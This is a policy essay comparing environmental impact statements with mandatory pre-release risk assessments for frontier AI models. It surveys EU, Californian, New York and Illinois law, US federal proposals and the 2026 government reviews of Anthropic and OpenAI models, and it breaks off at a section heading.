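# Mandatory impact assessments before the release of frontier AI models: how good they are, whether they improve, and who can review them

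## What a pre-deployment impact assessment is

A pre-deployment impact assessment is a document that a developer completes before releasing an AI model. It describes the harms the model is likely to cause and the measures against them. It concerns frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some laws require such an assessment, and some bills would. Environmental law has required similar assessments for decades. The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, obliges federal agencies to write a detailed statement of a project's environmental effects before they decide on it. The practice has since spread to nearly all countries, according to *Progressing quality control in environmental impact assessment beyond legislative compliance*, by Bond, Fischer and Fothergill. Specialists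 call the process an environmental impact assessment and the resulting document an impact statement.

Any mandatory impact assessment scheme, whether for a dam or an AI model, has to specify who writes the assessment, what it must predict, who reviews it and what consequences it has.

The party that wants to go ahead with a project nearly always writes the impact assessment. Under NEPA, that is the agency proposing the action. Under the European Union's directive, it is the project's developer. A 2014 amendment requires the developer to have competent experts prepare the report. AI companies likewise assess their own models, because nobody else knows enough about them. *A relationship and not a thing* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2022) argues that this arrangement has a built-in weakness, because a developer who does most or all of the documenting also chooses which consequences to document.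 The developer also has a motive not to look very hard, since courts can hold a company liable for failing to act on dangers it knew about or could have foreseen.

NEPA requires the document to make a wide range of predictions. The amended text, as published by the Department of Energy (2025), requires it to cover feasible alternatives to the proposal, the trade-off between short-term uses of the environment and its long-term productivity, and any irreversible commitment of federal resources. American AI bills are much narrower. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that every US bill current at the time defined catastrophic risk by a high threshold of deaths (more than 50 to 100) or of damage (more than $1 billion), while the EU also counted disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and environmental harm.

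Several bodies review an American impact statement. The lead agency must obtain comments from every federal agency with legal jurisdiction or special expertise. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews all other agencies' drafts, partly for the adequacy of their information, and publishes its comments. Members of the public can comment and go to court. Metcalf and colleagues think the right to go to court is essential, because a regulator that deals only with the companies it oversees tends to drift towards their priorities. Frontier AI has no settled reviewer yet, but candidates include private evaluators and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models.

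An environmental impact statement informs a decision but does not determine it. NASA, which writes these statements for its own projects, describes the analysis in *What is an Environmental Impact Statement?* as one of several factors that decision-makers consider. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, courts treat NEPA as a procedural statute that requires agencies to consider the environmental effects of what they propose and to inform the public that they have done so. NEPA would therefore not stop an agency from building a dam that it honestly reports will destroy a fishery.

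### The environmental sequence

EPA's *National Environmental Policy Act Review Process* sets out the steps as they stood in early 2025.

1. The agency decides whether its proposal needs a statement at all. Its procedures exclude whole categories of action that normally have no significant effect. For other proposals it can write a shorter environmental assessment, which ends either in a "finding of no significant impact" or in a decision to prepare the full statement. Roughly 99% of NEPA analyses never get past this step, by the estimate in the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025).
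2. Scoping comes next. The agency publishes a notice of intent, and works out with the public which issues and which alternatives the statement will examine. Whatever falls out here stays out, unless someone objects.
3. The agency publishes a draft.
4. Other agencies and the public have at least 45 days to comment on it.
5. The agency does more analysis if the comments call for it, then publishes a final statement that responds to the substantive ones. The final version also lists the people who prepared it, with their qualifications.
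6. After a wait of at least 30 days, the agency issues a record of decision. This explains the choice, describes the alternatives and sets out any plans for mitigation (measures that prevent or reduce a harm) and for monitoring.

If the project changes substantially or significant new information turns up, the agency has to write a supplement and publish it the same way.

The comment stage can become very large. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) contrasts a 1977 statement on storing oil in a Texas salt dome, which had fifteen pages of comments and replies, with a 2020 statement whose writers reported about 59,000 comments.

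Much of this sequence is no longer compulsory in the United States. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that used to write the government-wide rules, removed them through an interim rule in February 2025 and a final rule in January 2026 (*CEQ NEPA Rulemaking*). Most of the large departments replaced their own procedures in July 2025. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Agencies Significantly Narrowed NEPA Requirements, Changes Effective Immediately*, the new procedures generally make the draft statement optional, limit public comment and bar agencies from conducting new research to complete a review. The older sequence is still relevant here because agencies wrote most of the existing record under some version of it.

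### The AI sequence

AI developers have arrived at their own rough sequence of steps, largely through company safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares policies from developers including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The developer first tests what the new model can do in a few dangerous fields, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. It judges the risk by comparing the results with capability thresholds, the levels at which a capability would pose severe risk without new safeguards. If the model reaches a threshold, the developer adds safeguards by tightening security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and limiting what users can get from it. The developer then describes the process in a model report, usually called a "system card",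 and releases the model. The policies also commit developers to stopping a deployment if the dangerous capability emerges before the safeguards are ready.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed making much the same sequence a legal standard. The risk assessment would determine whether and how the developer deploys the model, with options from unrestricted release to no release, and the developer would repeat the assessment when significant new information appears. Those options are about the nearest thing in AI to the "alternatives" in an impact statement, and the repeat assessment resembles a supplement to one.

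AI model releases have no real counterpart to the draft impact statement. Under the older NEPA practice, outsiders read the draft analysis while the agency could still change the project. An AI developer decides internally what to assess, and usually publishes its model report on the day of release. Some of the analysis may never become public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) distinguishes public system cards from the private periodic reports that regulators receive under new rules in California, New York and the EU.

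In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that developers submit their models to a new body of independent technical experts for up to 30 days before release, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026). That is shorter than the 45 days the public got under NEPA practice just to comment on a draft.

### Tests, safety cases and licences

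An assessment differs from a capability test, a safety case and a licence, though proposals for regulating AI often run them together.

A capability test measures what a model can do under set conditions, for example whether it can break into a practice computer network. It is one input to the assessment. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that third parties have mostly tested models through external interfaces, although the risk also depends on how the developer uses and governs the model internally. A test score does not show how many people will get access to the model or whether the company's monitoring would catch misuse. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* more broadly criticizes reliance on laboratory tests of frontier models, and says they should be accompanied by, among other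 things, impact assessments of deployed systems' wider effects.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An impact assessment doesn't have to reach that conclusion, and an excellent one can conclude that the harm will be serious. In fact, a US agency writes a full impact statement only when it expects significant effects.

A licence is a government's permission to release a model. Anderljung and colleagues note that licences are common in aviation, drug manufacturing and banking. A government can require an assessment without requiring a licence, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of governance capacity, scores the two separately. Recent proposals tend to include both. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June 2026 framework calls for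 large developers to provide system cards and a risk report at least every six months. Amodei, the company's chief executive, also wants an agency able to block or pull any model that poses unacceptable risk. Hassabis's review would start as a voluntary assessment and become a licence once the protocol had proved itself. Models would then "be required to pass it to be deployed in the US market", as quoted in TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes mandatory vetting from the start to determine whether a model is safe to release.

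A weak assessment matters more under a licensing system, where the authority can refuse permission because of it. Where the developer only has to assess and publish, a weak assessment may delay the release or embarrass the developer, but the developer can still release the model.

### What "better" can mean

Nobody is very good at writing impact assessments yet. The case for requiring them now depends on the claim that, although early assessments will be poor, a legal duty, practice and competent review will improve them.

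Bond and colleagues report that researchers who graded impact statements against set criteria "usually found a slow and small increase in the quality" over time. They are less encouraging about the legal duty on its own. Building on earlier work by Leonard Ortolano, they list controls besides rules and courts, including professional standards for the people who write assessments and a central body that appraises their work. They argue that assessment is unlikely to be effective if nobody oversees these controls.

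But the word "quality" covers only part of what a supporter of assessments would hope for. Improvement could mean any of three things:

- Document quality is how complete, clear and methodologically sound the assessment is. A grader needs little more than the document and a list of criteria.
- Predictive accuracy is how far the forecast effects match what later happened. Checking it takes years of monitoring, and forecasts specific enough to be wrong.
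- Influence on the decision is whether anyone changed the project, added a safeguard or dropped the plan because of the assessment. This is the hardest to establish, because it requires a view of what the developer would have done otherwise.

Progress on one of these does not guarantee progress on the others. An agency can apply a sound method thoroughly and still get the answer wrong, so it matters that Bond and colleagues ask whether prediction methods are appropriate, not whether the predictions came true. An accurate forecast may go unread, while a mediocre document can do good if engineers fix a design because they know they will have to describe it in public. But Mehta and colleagues, drawing on a 1976 study, write that impact statements became justifications for projects and failed to hold anyone to account for the effects.

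For AI, predictive accuracy is the least developed of the three, because the data for checking forecasts is patchy. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts that data into records of where developers have integrated a model, records of how people use the resulting applications, and reports of incidents. Both the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a US government risk-management profile call for monitoring after release. But reporting to the public incident databases is voluntary, and their data is hard to combine, so a forecast that a given misuse is unlikely may go unchecked because no one has counted how often it happens.

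### Why use the environmental record, and where it fits badly

Environmental assessment is a useful comparison mainly because it has a track record. The Council on Environmental Quality counted 1,903 final impact statements published by US agencies between 2010 and 2024, excluding supplements. In many countries, researchers have graded impact statements, checked their predictions and debated their effects on decisions. The process also resembles pre-deployment assessment of AI models in that an interested party writes the assessment, outsiders review it, and someone decides afterwards.

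A dam's assessors know which valley will flood and who lives there, whereas a frontier model has countless uses, most of which its developer will never see. In the Hyperdimensional essay *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, the policy writer Dean Ball concedes that an assessment might be sensible for a single-purpose system, such as a bank's loan-scoring system. He thinks it makes almost no sense for a general model with a "nearly infinite range of tasks". He imagines a dentist who must describe a chatbot's purpose and intended uses before trying it, but who can't learn what it is good for without trying it. Ball was criticizing laws that make businesses assess AI for possible discrimination, and he set the frontier-safety bills aside. Those bills avoid some of the problem because they cover a few catastrophic harms, but uses are still hard to foresee, and this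 affects predictive accuracy most.

The other difference is speed. For final statements issued in 2024, the median time from notice of intent to final statement was 2.2 years. Only 118 of the 1,903 took a year or less, and 15 took between thirteen and fourteen years. In 2023 Congress imposed a two-year deadline, which an agency can extend. Frontier models succeed one another within weeks or months. This pace supports the claim about learning in one respect, because an AI developer may write several model reports in the time an agency needs for one statement, and so gains practice faster. It also weakens the claim, because reviewers have far less time for each document and a developer may have replaced a model before anyone knows whether the forecasts about it were right.

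## Laws and bills that require an assessment before release

Four enacted laws require developers of frontier models to report on a model's risks by the time they release it: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Under all four, a developer that has filed the required documents can release the model without waiting for anyone to read them. The EU can later order the model off the market, while the state laws provide only for fines.

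The US federal government has no equivalent law, but in June 2026 it forced one company to withdraw its newest models and got another to postpone a general release. Members of Congress, advocacy groups and one of those companies have since proposed ways to write that kind of power into law or to limit it.

### The three state laws

California's law came first, and the other two copy most of it. It took effect in January 2026 and adopts key elements of a report by a California expert working group, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's note *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The law covers every developer of such a model, but most duties apply only to "large" developers, which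 have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates.

The developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new model. A smaller developer's report needs only basic information, including the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its own safety framework. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

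The law covers only three ways a model could cause a catastrophe: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. So a developer doesn't have to assess, for example, mass unemployment or a chatbot's effect on teenagers.

The law also doesn't tell the developer how to assess the risks it does cover. A large developer writes its own safety framework, which has to explain how it sets capability thresholds, chooses mitigations, uses third parties and reviews its assessments when deciding whether to release. The developer's framework defines when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report. A California State Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these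 disclosures". A developer can therefore lawfully do a thin assessment if it committed to nothing more in its framework.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation when a large developer publishes no compliant report, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time are exempt. These rules usefully punish dishonesty and broken promises, but they also give companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because they can be fined for breaking any specific promise. The maximum fine for one violation is also small, at 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to it, and the penalty section does not mention smaller developers.

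The public can read the transparency report, except for what the developer redacts to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. The public cannot read these assessments, and the summaries are exempt from the public-records law. Using a model internally does not count as deploying it, so a company can use a model for its own work for months before it must publish a transparency report.

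New York's RAISE Act was originally much stricter. The version the legislature passed in 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Such harm included the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, according to the National Law Review. The bill also required large developers to have an independent audit every year. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing changes with the legislature. She wrote in a memorandum that the bill's broad obligations lacked "adequate specificity". The amendments removed both the ban and the audit requirement. Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

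The amending bill, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), copies California's report requirement almost word for word, effective from January 2027. Repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million, and developers have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The most promising addition for document quality is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write rules that may include "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office could use this power to specify what an adequate report contains without new legislation. Neither California's law nor Illinois's gives its agency a comparable power.

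New York also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement only has to list the company's names, offices, main owners and contact people, and need not mention the model's risks. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

Illinois has the same filing rule, and it also requires the audit that New York dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, calls the audit a first for a US state AI law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance. The auditor receives the unredacted documents, then reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied", on any material deviations, and on the developer's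 internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The audit will catch a company that skips tests it promised in its framework, but not necessarily one that chose its tests badly, because the law requires the auditor to check compliance, not whether the assessment reached the right answer. Because the audit is annual, a developer may have released a model and replaced it before the auditor looks at the model's report.

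In Illinois, the filing rule takes effect in January 2027, and the safety framework and audit requirements take effect in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm thinks the three states have together created a de facto national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in all of them.

### The European model report

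The EU's AI Act applies to more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can designate others. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The details are in a Code of Practice, published in 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply, though those that don't sign must show it some other way.

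The code requires a much more demanding model report than any document the state laws require. The developer must describe the model and how it behaves, document how it identified and analysed the risks, and include the reports of outside evaluators or explain why there are none. It must also justify going ahead by explaining why it judges the risks acceptable, what safety margin remains, and under what foreseeable conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. Stating those conditions gives reviewers a way to check later how accurate the developer's predictions were. California requires a summary of the assessment and its results, which a developer can supply without defending its decision to release the model.

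Signatories send the European report to the Commission's AI Office and publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The AI Office must have the report by the time the model goes on the market, but a developer acting in good faith that has sent an interim version can deliver the full report up to 15 business days, or about three weeks, after release.

The AI Office's powers after a release partly make up for its lack of advance warning. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, demand further mitigation, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million.

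### The informal reviews of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it said had breakthrough hacking abilities. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for frontier models and expressly ruled out reading it as a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, removing both from public access. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) gives this chronology.

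According to Third Way, the order came after another company found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The order was not based on an assessment of the two models against their rivals. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the suspension lasted nearly three weeks. The administration then lifted it without explaining why or saying what had changed to make the model safe.

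Before launching its new model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities. At the government's request, it began on 26 June with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this bad news and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. In early August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework but declined to publish it.

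The Center for American Progress, a think tank very critical of Trump, calls the result a de facto licensing system. That is hard to dispute in Anthropic's case. OpenAI's case is less clear because it agreed to the request, and the think tank reasonably infers the pressure from what had just happened to its competitor. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, likewise says the administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria".

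The informal system has power over release, which the state laws lack, but it doesn't define a satisfactory assessment. Nobody outside the government knows which findings about Fable justified the suspension or which ones ended it, so a company would have little information to help it write a better report next time.

### Proposals in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a Department of Energy testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part before releasing a model and give the department whatever it asked for, potentially including code, training data and model weights. Those that deployed a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill doesn't set a score that a model has to reach before release.

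The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat), relies on independent verifiers, private organisations that the government would license to check developers' safety claims. According to Third Way, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model, even while it is still in development. Third Way objects that the bill doesn't require anyone, public or private, to decide before release whether a model should be released, so a model could reach the public before a verifier checks it.

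Anthropic's earlier *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* called only for disclosure. Developers would publish a safety framework, publish a system card at release, and have 30 days to correct a violation. The proposal included no power to stop a model. Anthropic's June 2026 framework proposed such a power, and in October the company's representatives took a draft bill to lawmakers.

CNA summarises details of that draft that Politico obtained. Developers would have to test their models, be open about the findings and submit to periodic evaluation by independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. The government could block a model's release or use only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model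 evading its developer's control. Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency or official could order a suspension.

The bill seems to reflect the company's experience of a suspension that didn't involve a judge. It would also override certain state laws, including California's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, found it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

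Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have held their own talks. In mid-October, when CNA reported on Anthropic's draft, Congress had not passed any federal AI law and was out of session until after the November midterm elections.

| Instrument | Trigger | Deadline relative to release | Required contents | Who sees it | If it is poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force or enacted** | | | | | |
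| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | Systemic-risk model, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Model behaviour, risk analysis, mitigation, outside evaluations, reasons for going ahead | EU AI Office; public summary where necessary | Commission can demand changes, restrict or recall the model, and fine up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
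| California SB 53 (in force) | New or substantially modified model above 10²⁶ operations; full duties above $500 million revenue | Before or at release | Uses and restrictions; large developers add summaries of risk assessments, results and outside evaluators' involvement | Public, with redactions | Fine up to $1 million if non-compliant, false or contrary to the developer's own framework; no power to block |
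| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As California | As California; company filing also needed | As California, plus anything the state office adds by rule | Public, with redactions | Fine up to $1 million, then $3 million; no power to block on the model's risk |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | As California | As California; company filing also needed | As California, in machine-readable form | Public, with redactions; yearly auditor sees everything | Fine up to $1 million, then $3 million; no power to block on the model's risk |
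| **Proposed** | | | | | |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Model above 10²⁶ operations | Before release | Code, data, weights and other material on request | Department of Energy | No deployment without compliance; at least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Frontier model | No decision required before release | Safety claims and procedures, for a verifier to check | Verifier; Commerce within 72 hours of a finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict the model |
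| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) and draft bill (October 2026) | The most powerful models | System card for the model; risk report at least every six months; periodic evaluation | Test findings and independent evaluation | Public and evaluators; Commerce within 72 hours of a finding of imminent risk | Judge can suspend the model at Commerce's request |

### Whether publishing an assessment is enough

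The case for requiring only disclosure is modest, and the California legislature made most of it in the opening findings of SB 53. The large developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A legal duty would fix that, and would give the government and the public timely information while everyone was still learning what the risks are. Hochul's complaint about specificity also supports requiring only disclosure, because a state will struggle to punish people for taking unreasonable risks if it can't yet define them.

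Disclosure lets researchers find flaws in an assessment and customers switch to another model, but only after the model is released. For many harms that is soon enough, since a company can tighten safeguards or withdraw a model it runs on its own servers. It is too late if the first incident is catastrophic, or if the developer has published the weights, because nobody can recall the copies. Much of the dispute is therefore about how likely an irreversible first incident is and whether a reviewer could spot it in advance.

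Third Way proposes mandatory vetting that would bar any model that fails from the market. It argues that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and that a company can withdraw from a voluntary review at any time. It also argues that the White House already exercises a veto, so the choice is whether that veto should have rules.

The last point is the strongest, at least while the informal reviews continue. The comparison with other products is weaker than it looks. American regulators license nuclear plants and approve drugs, but carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the regulator checks them and orders recalls afterwards. Cars are closer to a middle position, in which the government defines "safe enough" but doesn't inspect each product before sale.

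ARI proposes a federal regulator that would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks and raise them over time, without ever lowering the level of protection. Its examiners would test models and inspect the companies. ARI objects that the state laws do not guarantee an adequate framework, so a developer can meet its own standard by setting it low. ARI says the regulator should rarely need its emergency power to halt a model, because each framework would already state the conditions for stopping. But ARI also wants development or deployment to halt during any dispute over whether a mitigation is adequate. A determined regulator could use that rule to block quite a lot of development and deployment.

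Opponents of blocking powers can argue that blocking a release is a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it happens. American courts presume such orders unconstitutional, but nobody knows whether releasing a model counts as speech. In the nearest precedent, which also involved export controls, a federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption source code. The panel held that the export licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, but the court later withdrew that opinion for a rehearing, so it isn't binding. Model weights are also harder to defend as speech than source code, because people can't read them.

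One reply is that the government would be blocking a capability, such as help with a biological weapon, rather than an opinion. The other is that the Supreme Court has allowed review in advance under certain procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, it required that any restraint be brief, that a court rule promptly and that the censor carry the burden of proof. The newer proposals include similar safeguards. Anthropic's draft requires a judge's involvement from the start. Under ARI's blueprint, an emergency order lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court, where it must show substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

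The informal system lacks these safeguards, and the Center for American Progress worries that an administration could secretly demand changes to what a model says as a condition of its release. It offers no evidence that this has happened. But the fear isn't far-fetched, because the administration has already issued an order against "woke AI", and the speech objection is much stronger against secret review than against a statute that gives a judge a role.

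The practical objection to these requirements is delay. Third Way concedes that an agency such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act, much longer than the gap between frontier models. To limit delays, it proposes making every decision temporary and reversible where possible, and releasing models in tiers, starting with the defenders of critical infrastructure. Giving defenders early access helps because holding back a model that finds software flaws also keeps it from the people who repair them. But someone has to choose the defenders, and the Center for American Progress imagines an administration naming one political party a "trusted partner" before an election and leaving out the other.

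The 2026 reviews delayed the broad release of GPT-5.6 by twelve days and left Anthropic's models unavailable for nearly three weeks. Hassabis's proposed 30-day limit would not be a dramatic change from that. But those reviews were one-off decisions, and a mandatory system would have to process every frontier model with a government testing body that is widely considered too small.

The remaining objection is that large companies can afford vetting and new competitors can't. Drafters usually respond by setting a threshold that exempts smaller developers. The state laws apply their main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and ARI's plan covers only developers that have trained a model above 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Third Way says that vetting must not be so onerous that it deters competition, but doesn't explain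 how to prevent this.

Thresholds protect small companies only while they stay small, so a newcomer would face the full cost at about the moment it began to threaten the leaders. ARI also expects that models trained with less computing power may eventually match today's frontier, which would force the regulator either to lower the threshold and catch smaller firms or to leave capable models outside the system. Government discretion may be a greater danger to competition than paperwork. Third Way points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to Fable 5, but the government responded to it very differently. The company that lost out in that case was an incumbent.

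Blocking could also make the assessments less honest. If a frank warning can block a model's release, the people writing the assessment have more reason to soften it than if the worst outcome were bad press. To address this, Third Way would have CAISI or an independent verifier make the decision instead of the developer. ARI would keep the developer's own framework but have examiners check whether the developer follows it and whether it is adequate. Private verifiers might eventually help check compliance, but only the government would judge whether the framework is adequate.

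## What an assessment of a general-purpose model can cover

Scoping, the choice of which effects to assess, is much harder for a general-purpose model than for a dam. The same model can draft a letter, find a flaw in a power company's software or screen job applicants, and its developer doesn't control which of these tasks people use it for.

The assessor therefore needs some other way to limit the task. The assessment could cover every foreseeable use, cover a short list of catastrophic risks, or measure what the model can do regardless of who uses it.

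### Three possible scopes

An impact assessment that covers every foreseeable use comes closest to what people usually expect, but it leaves out whatever nobody foresaw. In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, published on openparliament.ca, University of Michigan professor Christian Sandvig divided the harms of algorithms into foreseeable and unforeseeable ones, and feared that the unforeseeable group was "quite large". Even a chatbot's foreseeable uses are far too many for one document. An assessor would have to write a sentence or two about each, or pick the few that seemed most important, which amounts to using a short list.

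A short list of catastrophic risks, such as the three in California's law, limits the work and lets testers design experiments for each risk. It deliberately leaves out everything else, and it also misses any catastrophe that its drafters didn't think of. Watkins, Moss and colleagues, in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, say that defining an impact is an ethical choice that puts one set of concerns or communities ahead of another. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert report behind California's law, says that it does not cover AI's effects on work, the environmental effects of data centres or the full range of misuse, which is reasonable given its limited brief.

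The third scope, capabilities, avoids the need to predict uses. If a model can find serious software flaws, this matters regardless of whom the developer marketed it to. But a capability test leaves out the circumstances of use and misses harms that require no unusual capability. A chatbot that gives slightly worse advice to one ethnic group could harm a lot of people, and a test for weapons knowledge would not detect this. Metcalf and colleagues argue that documentation limited to the technical components that interest the developer is of little use to the public.

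Testers can't measure every capability either, so they need a list. Company safety policies generally combine the second and third scopes by using catastrophic risks to decide which capabilities to test. This is workable, but it leaves out everyday harms and any dangerous ability that nobody thought to look for.

Watkins and colleagues point out that assessments made in advance rely on existing information, such as earlier uses and test results. Assessing foreseeable uses is therefore more practical for an established developer than it first appears. A company releasing the tenth model in a series has records of how people used the ninth, although the new model will also have some new uses.

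### Ball's objection, worked through

Dean Ball's argument is about the first of these scopes. His Hyperdimensional essay responded to a group of state bills resembling Colorado's SB 205, the only such bill that had passed when he wrote. The bills would require AI developers, and businesses that use AI in important decisions, to write an impact assessment and a risk management plan before deployment. These documents would have to cover harm to groups that civil rights law protects, including unintended harm.

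Colorado's law requires an assessment to describe the system's purpose, intended uses, deployment context and benefits. This suits the bank in Ball's example but not the dentist, who would have to write the description before trying the chatbot. He could revise it later, but he would always need a fixed plan for a tool that is valuable partly because he can use it without one.

The same contrast can arise within one company. Suppose it trains a classifier on its past hiring decisions to choose which applicants to interview. The purpose is easy to state, and the people affected are the applicants. An obvious danger is that past managers favoured men and the classifier may do the same, which the company can check. If the classifier selects 300 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women, the women's selection rate is 60% of the men's. US employment guidelines published in 1978 treated a ratio below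 80% as a sign of possible discrimination. The assessor would report the problem, and the company could retrain the classifier and check the selection rates again in the next round of applications.

Now suppose the company gives all its employees a chatbot, and someone in the personnel department uses it to tidy up an email, write interview questions and summarize forty CVs. Tidying up the email involves no selection rate to calculate. The interview questions might put somebody at a disadvantage, but it is hard to say whom. The CV summaries could easily affect who gets a job, but nobody planned this use when the company bought the software, so an assessment written then would not have covered it.

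The company could require a new assessment for each new use. Ball predicts that firms would then centralize their AI plans, discourage employees from experimenting, stick with outdated policies to avoid paperwork, and monitor staff to make sure they comply. He cites work by Jeffrey Ding, who studies how technologies spread, for the claim that central plans slow the adoption of general-purpose technologies. But these are forecasts about laws that had not taken effect, and Ball has no data from firms that complied with one.

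This kind of assessment needs a settled use, but a general-purpose model can have one, which answers part of his argument. If the personnel department decides that the chatbot will summarize every CV from now on, the company can assess that use in much the same way as the classifier, by submitting identical CVs under men's and women's names and comparing the summaries.

Scassa makes a similar distinction in *Canada's proposed AI Register* when discussing which uses of AI government officials should disclose. An official who occasionally uses a chatbot to summarize reading material may not need to disclose it, but an agency that systematically uses AI to summarize the evidence in its cases should, and might also need an impact assessment. She admits that the boundary can be unclear, since an internal summary may shape public policy.

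Ball would instead exempt generative foundation models from these laws completely. Taken literally, this would mean an employer had to assess a purpose-built classifier used to screen applicants, but not a chatbot used for the same job. That exemption is broader than his argument justifies. A commenter on the essay thought the dentist in Ball's example would be irresponsible to reorganize a practice around a system he didn't understand, but allowed that an impact assessment might be a bad way to prevent this. A better amendment might let the dentist experiment on invented records and require an assessment only once the system affects real patients' prices or treatment.

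### Does the objection apply to developers?

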